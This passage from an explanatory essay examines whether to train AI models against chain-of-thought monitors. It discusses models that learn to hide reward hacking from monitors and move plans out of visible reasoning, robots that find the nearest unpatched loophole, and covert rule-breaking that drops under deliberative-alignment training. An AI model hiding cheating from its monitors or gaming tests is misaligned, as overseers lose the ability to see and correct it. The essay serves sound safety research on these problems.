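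The same review doesn't apply its defense of probes to monitors that read a model's reasoning. A developer can train new probes on other data or other parts of the model, but if a plan moves out of the written reasoning, no reader of that reasoning will find it. People can also read a chain of thought directly, so they lose more if it is damaged than if a probe is.

Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into a part for the output and a part for the reasoning, and ask whether the two conflict. The two parts conflict if, for example, the task rewards a hack and a monitor penalizes mentioning it, and the researchers predict that such conflicts make the reasoning less informative. Rewarding clear writing usually creates no such conflict. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor and were also difficult for models to optimize.

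The framework may also explain why OpenAI saw little change when it deliberately rewarded reasoning for properties such as sounding confident, since those rewards probably didn't conflict with the task.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Yudkowsky accepts that some of the pressure goes toward better thoughts, and Nanda wants some detectors held back for checking. Current evidence supports a much stronger case against penalizing written reasoning than against penalizing outputs, particularly when the task still rewards cheating.

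Developers can also train reasoning without giving the model a monitor to evade. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly had made it leave out steps. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model with their mutual-information reward alone. On science questions, the reward recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. They saw no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning on request, which would have been a warning sign.

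### Learning a restriction from many patches

Yudkowsky's programmers failed because each patch covered only one more drug. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving an AI many patches and having it work out what they have in common.

Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its designers forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one. When they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. A robot that could generalize would conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong hoped that more varied patches, such as bans on vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings, might eventually lead an AI to infer that it shouldn't imprison children.

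Models do generalize beyond the specific cases penalized in training, but not always in the intended direction. Skaf and colleagues' model learned to avoid a whole category of names, but it changed only its wording. Penalties on visible cheating are consistent with two lessons, "don't cheat" and "don't let the monitor see it". More penalties help only if some of them distinguish between the two, for example by targeting hidden cheating found by another method.

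Armstrong similarly worried that the AI might just learn to manipulate the people writing the patches. A commenter suggested that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colors. Another replied that the bad lesson is sometimes simpler. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is easier to learn than what they value. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't explain which parts he rejected.

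### Removing the reward and teaching the reasons

McBarnet argued that better drafting can't end creative compliance while people still want to avoid the law's purpose. In AI training, the closest equivalent to changing what people want is to give the model less reason to cheat.

The most direct ways to avoid substitution are to close the loophole in the task and to use easier problems, where honest work earns more reward. Neither depends on a monitor, though someone has to find a loophole before closing it. Inoculation prompting, which permits the cheat during training, had mixed results.

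Developers also try to teach models why a norm exists. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude gives reasons for many of the behaviors it asks for. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that Anthropic appears to train Claude on the document itself and to use its principles to critique and grade answers. OpenAI organized its October 2026 Model Spec around five values and wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

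Deliberative alignment is one example of such training. A copy of the model is given a written policy and reasons about how that policy applies to a request. The developer keeps the samples that follow the policy, then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without being given the policy. In a later stage, a judge scores the answers, and in OpenAI's original version it had no access to the reasoning.

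OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used a version of this method to discourage covert rule-breaking. According to figures quoted in a reader comment on Mowshowitz's post, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These figures measure the models' actions, so the effect went beyond wording. But the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning reasons and how much from training on good examples, and a model that recognized the tests could also have scored well.

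*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests using the same approach after a monitor finds a cheat. A language model would describe the cheat at several levels of generality, the developer would turn the description into a principle, and the model being trained would learn to reason from that principle. This is close to Armstrong's proposal, except that the developer states the general lesson instead of hoping the model will infer it. It may also reduce the incentive to hide, because the model learns from examples of good behavior and doesn't lose reward for describing bad behavior.

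Byrnes doubts that this kind of training will keep working as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's development. Such training relies on a pattern in human writing, where people who say they will be honest are usually fairly honest afterward. As training moves a model further from that writing, the link between stating a value and acting on it may weaken. A useful experiment would train two models on the same norms, include the reasons for those norms in only one model's training, and then reward both for a cheat that the norms don't mention.
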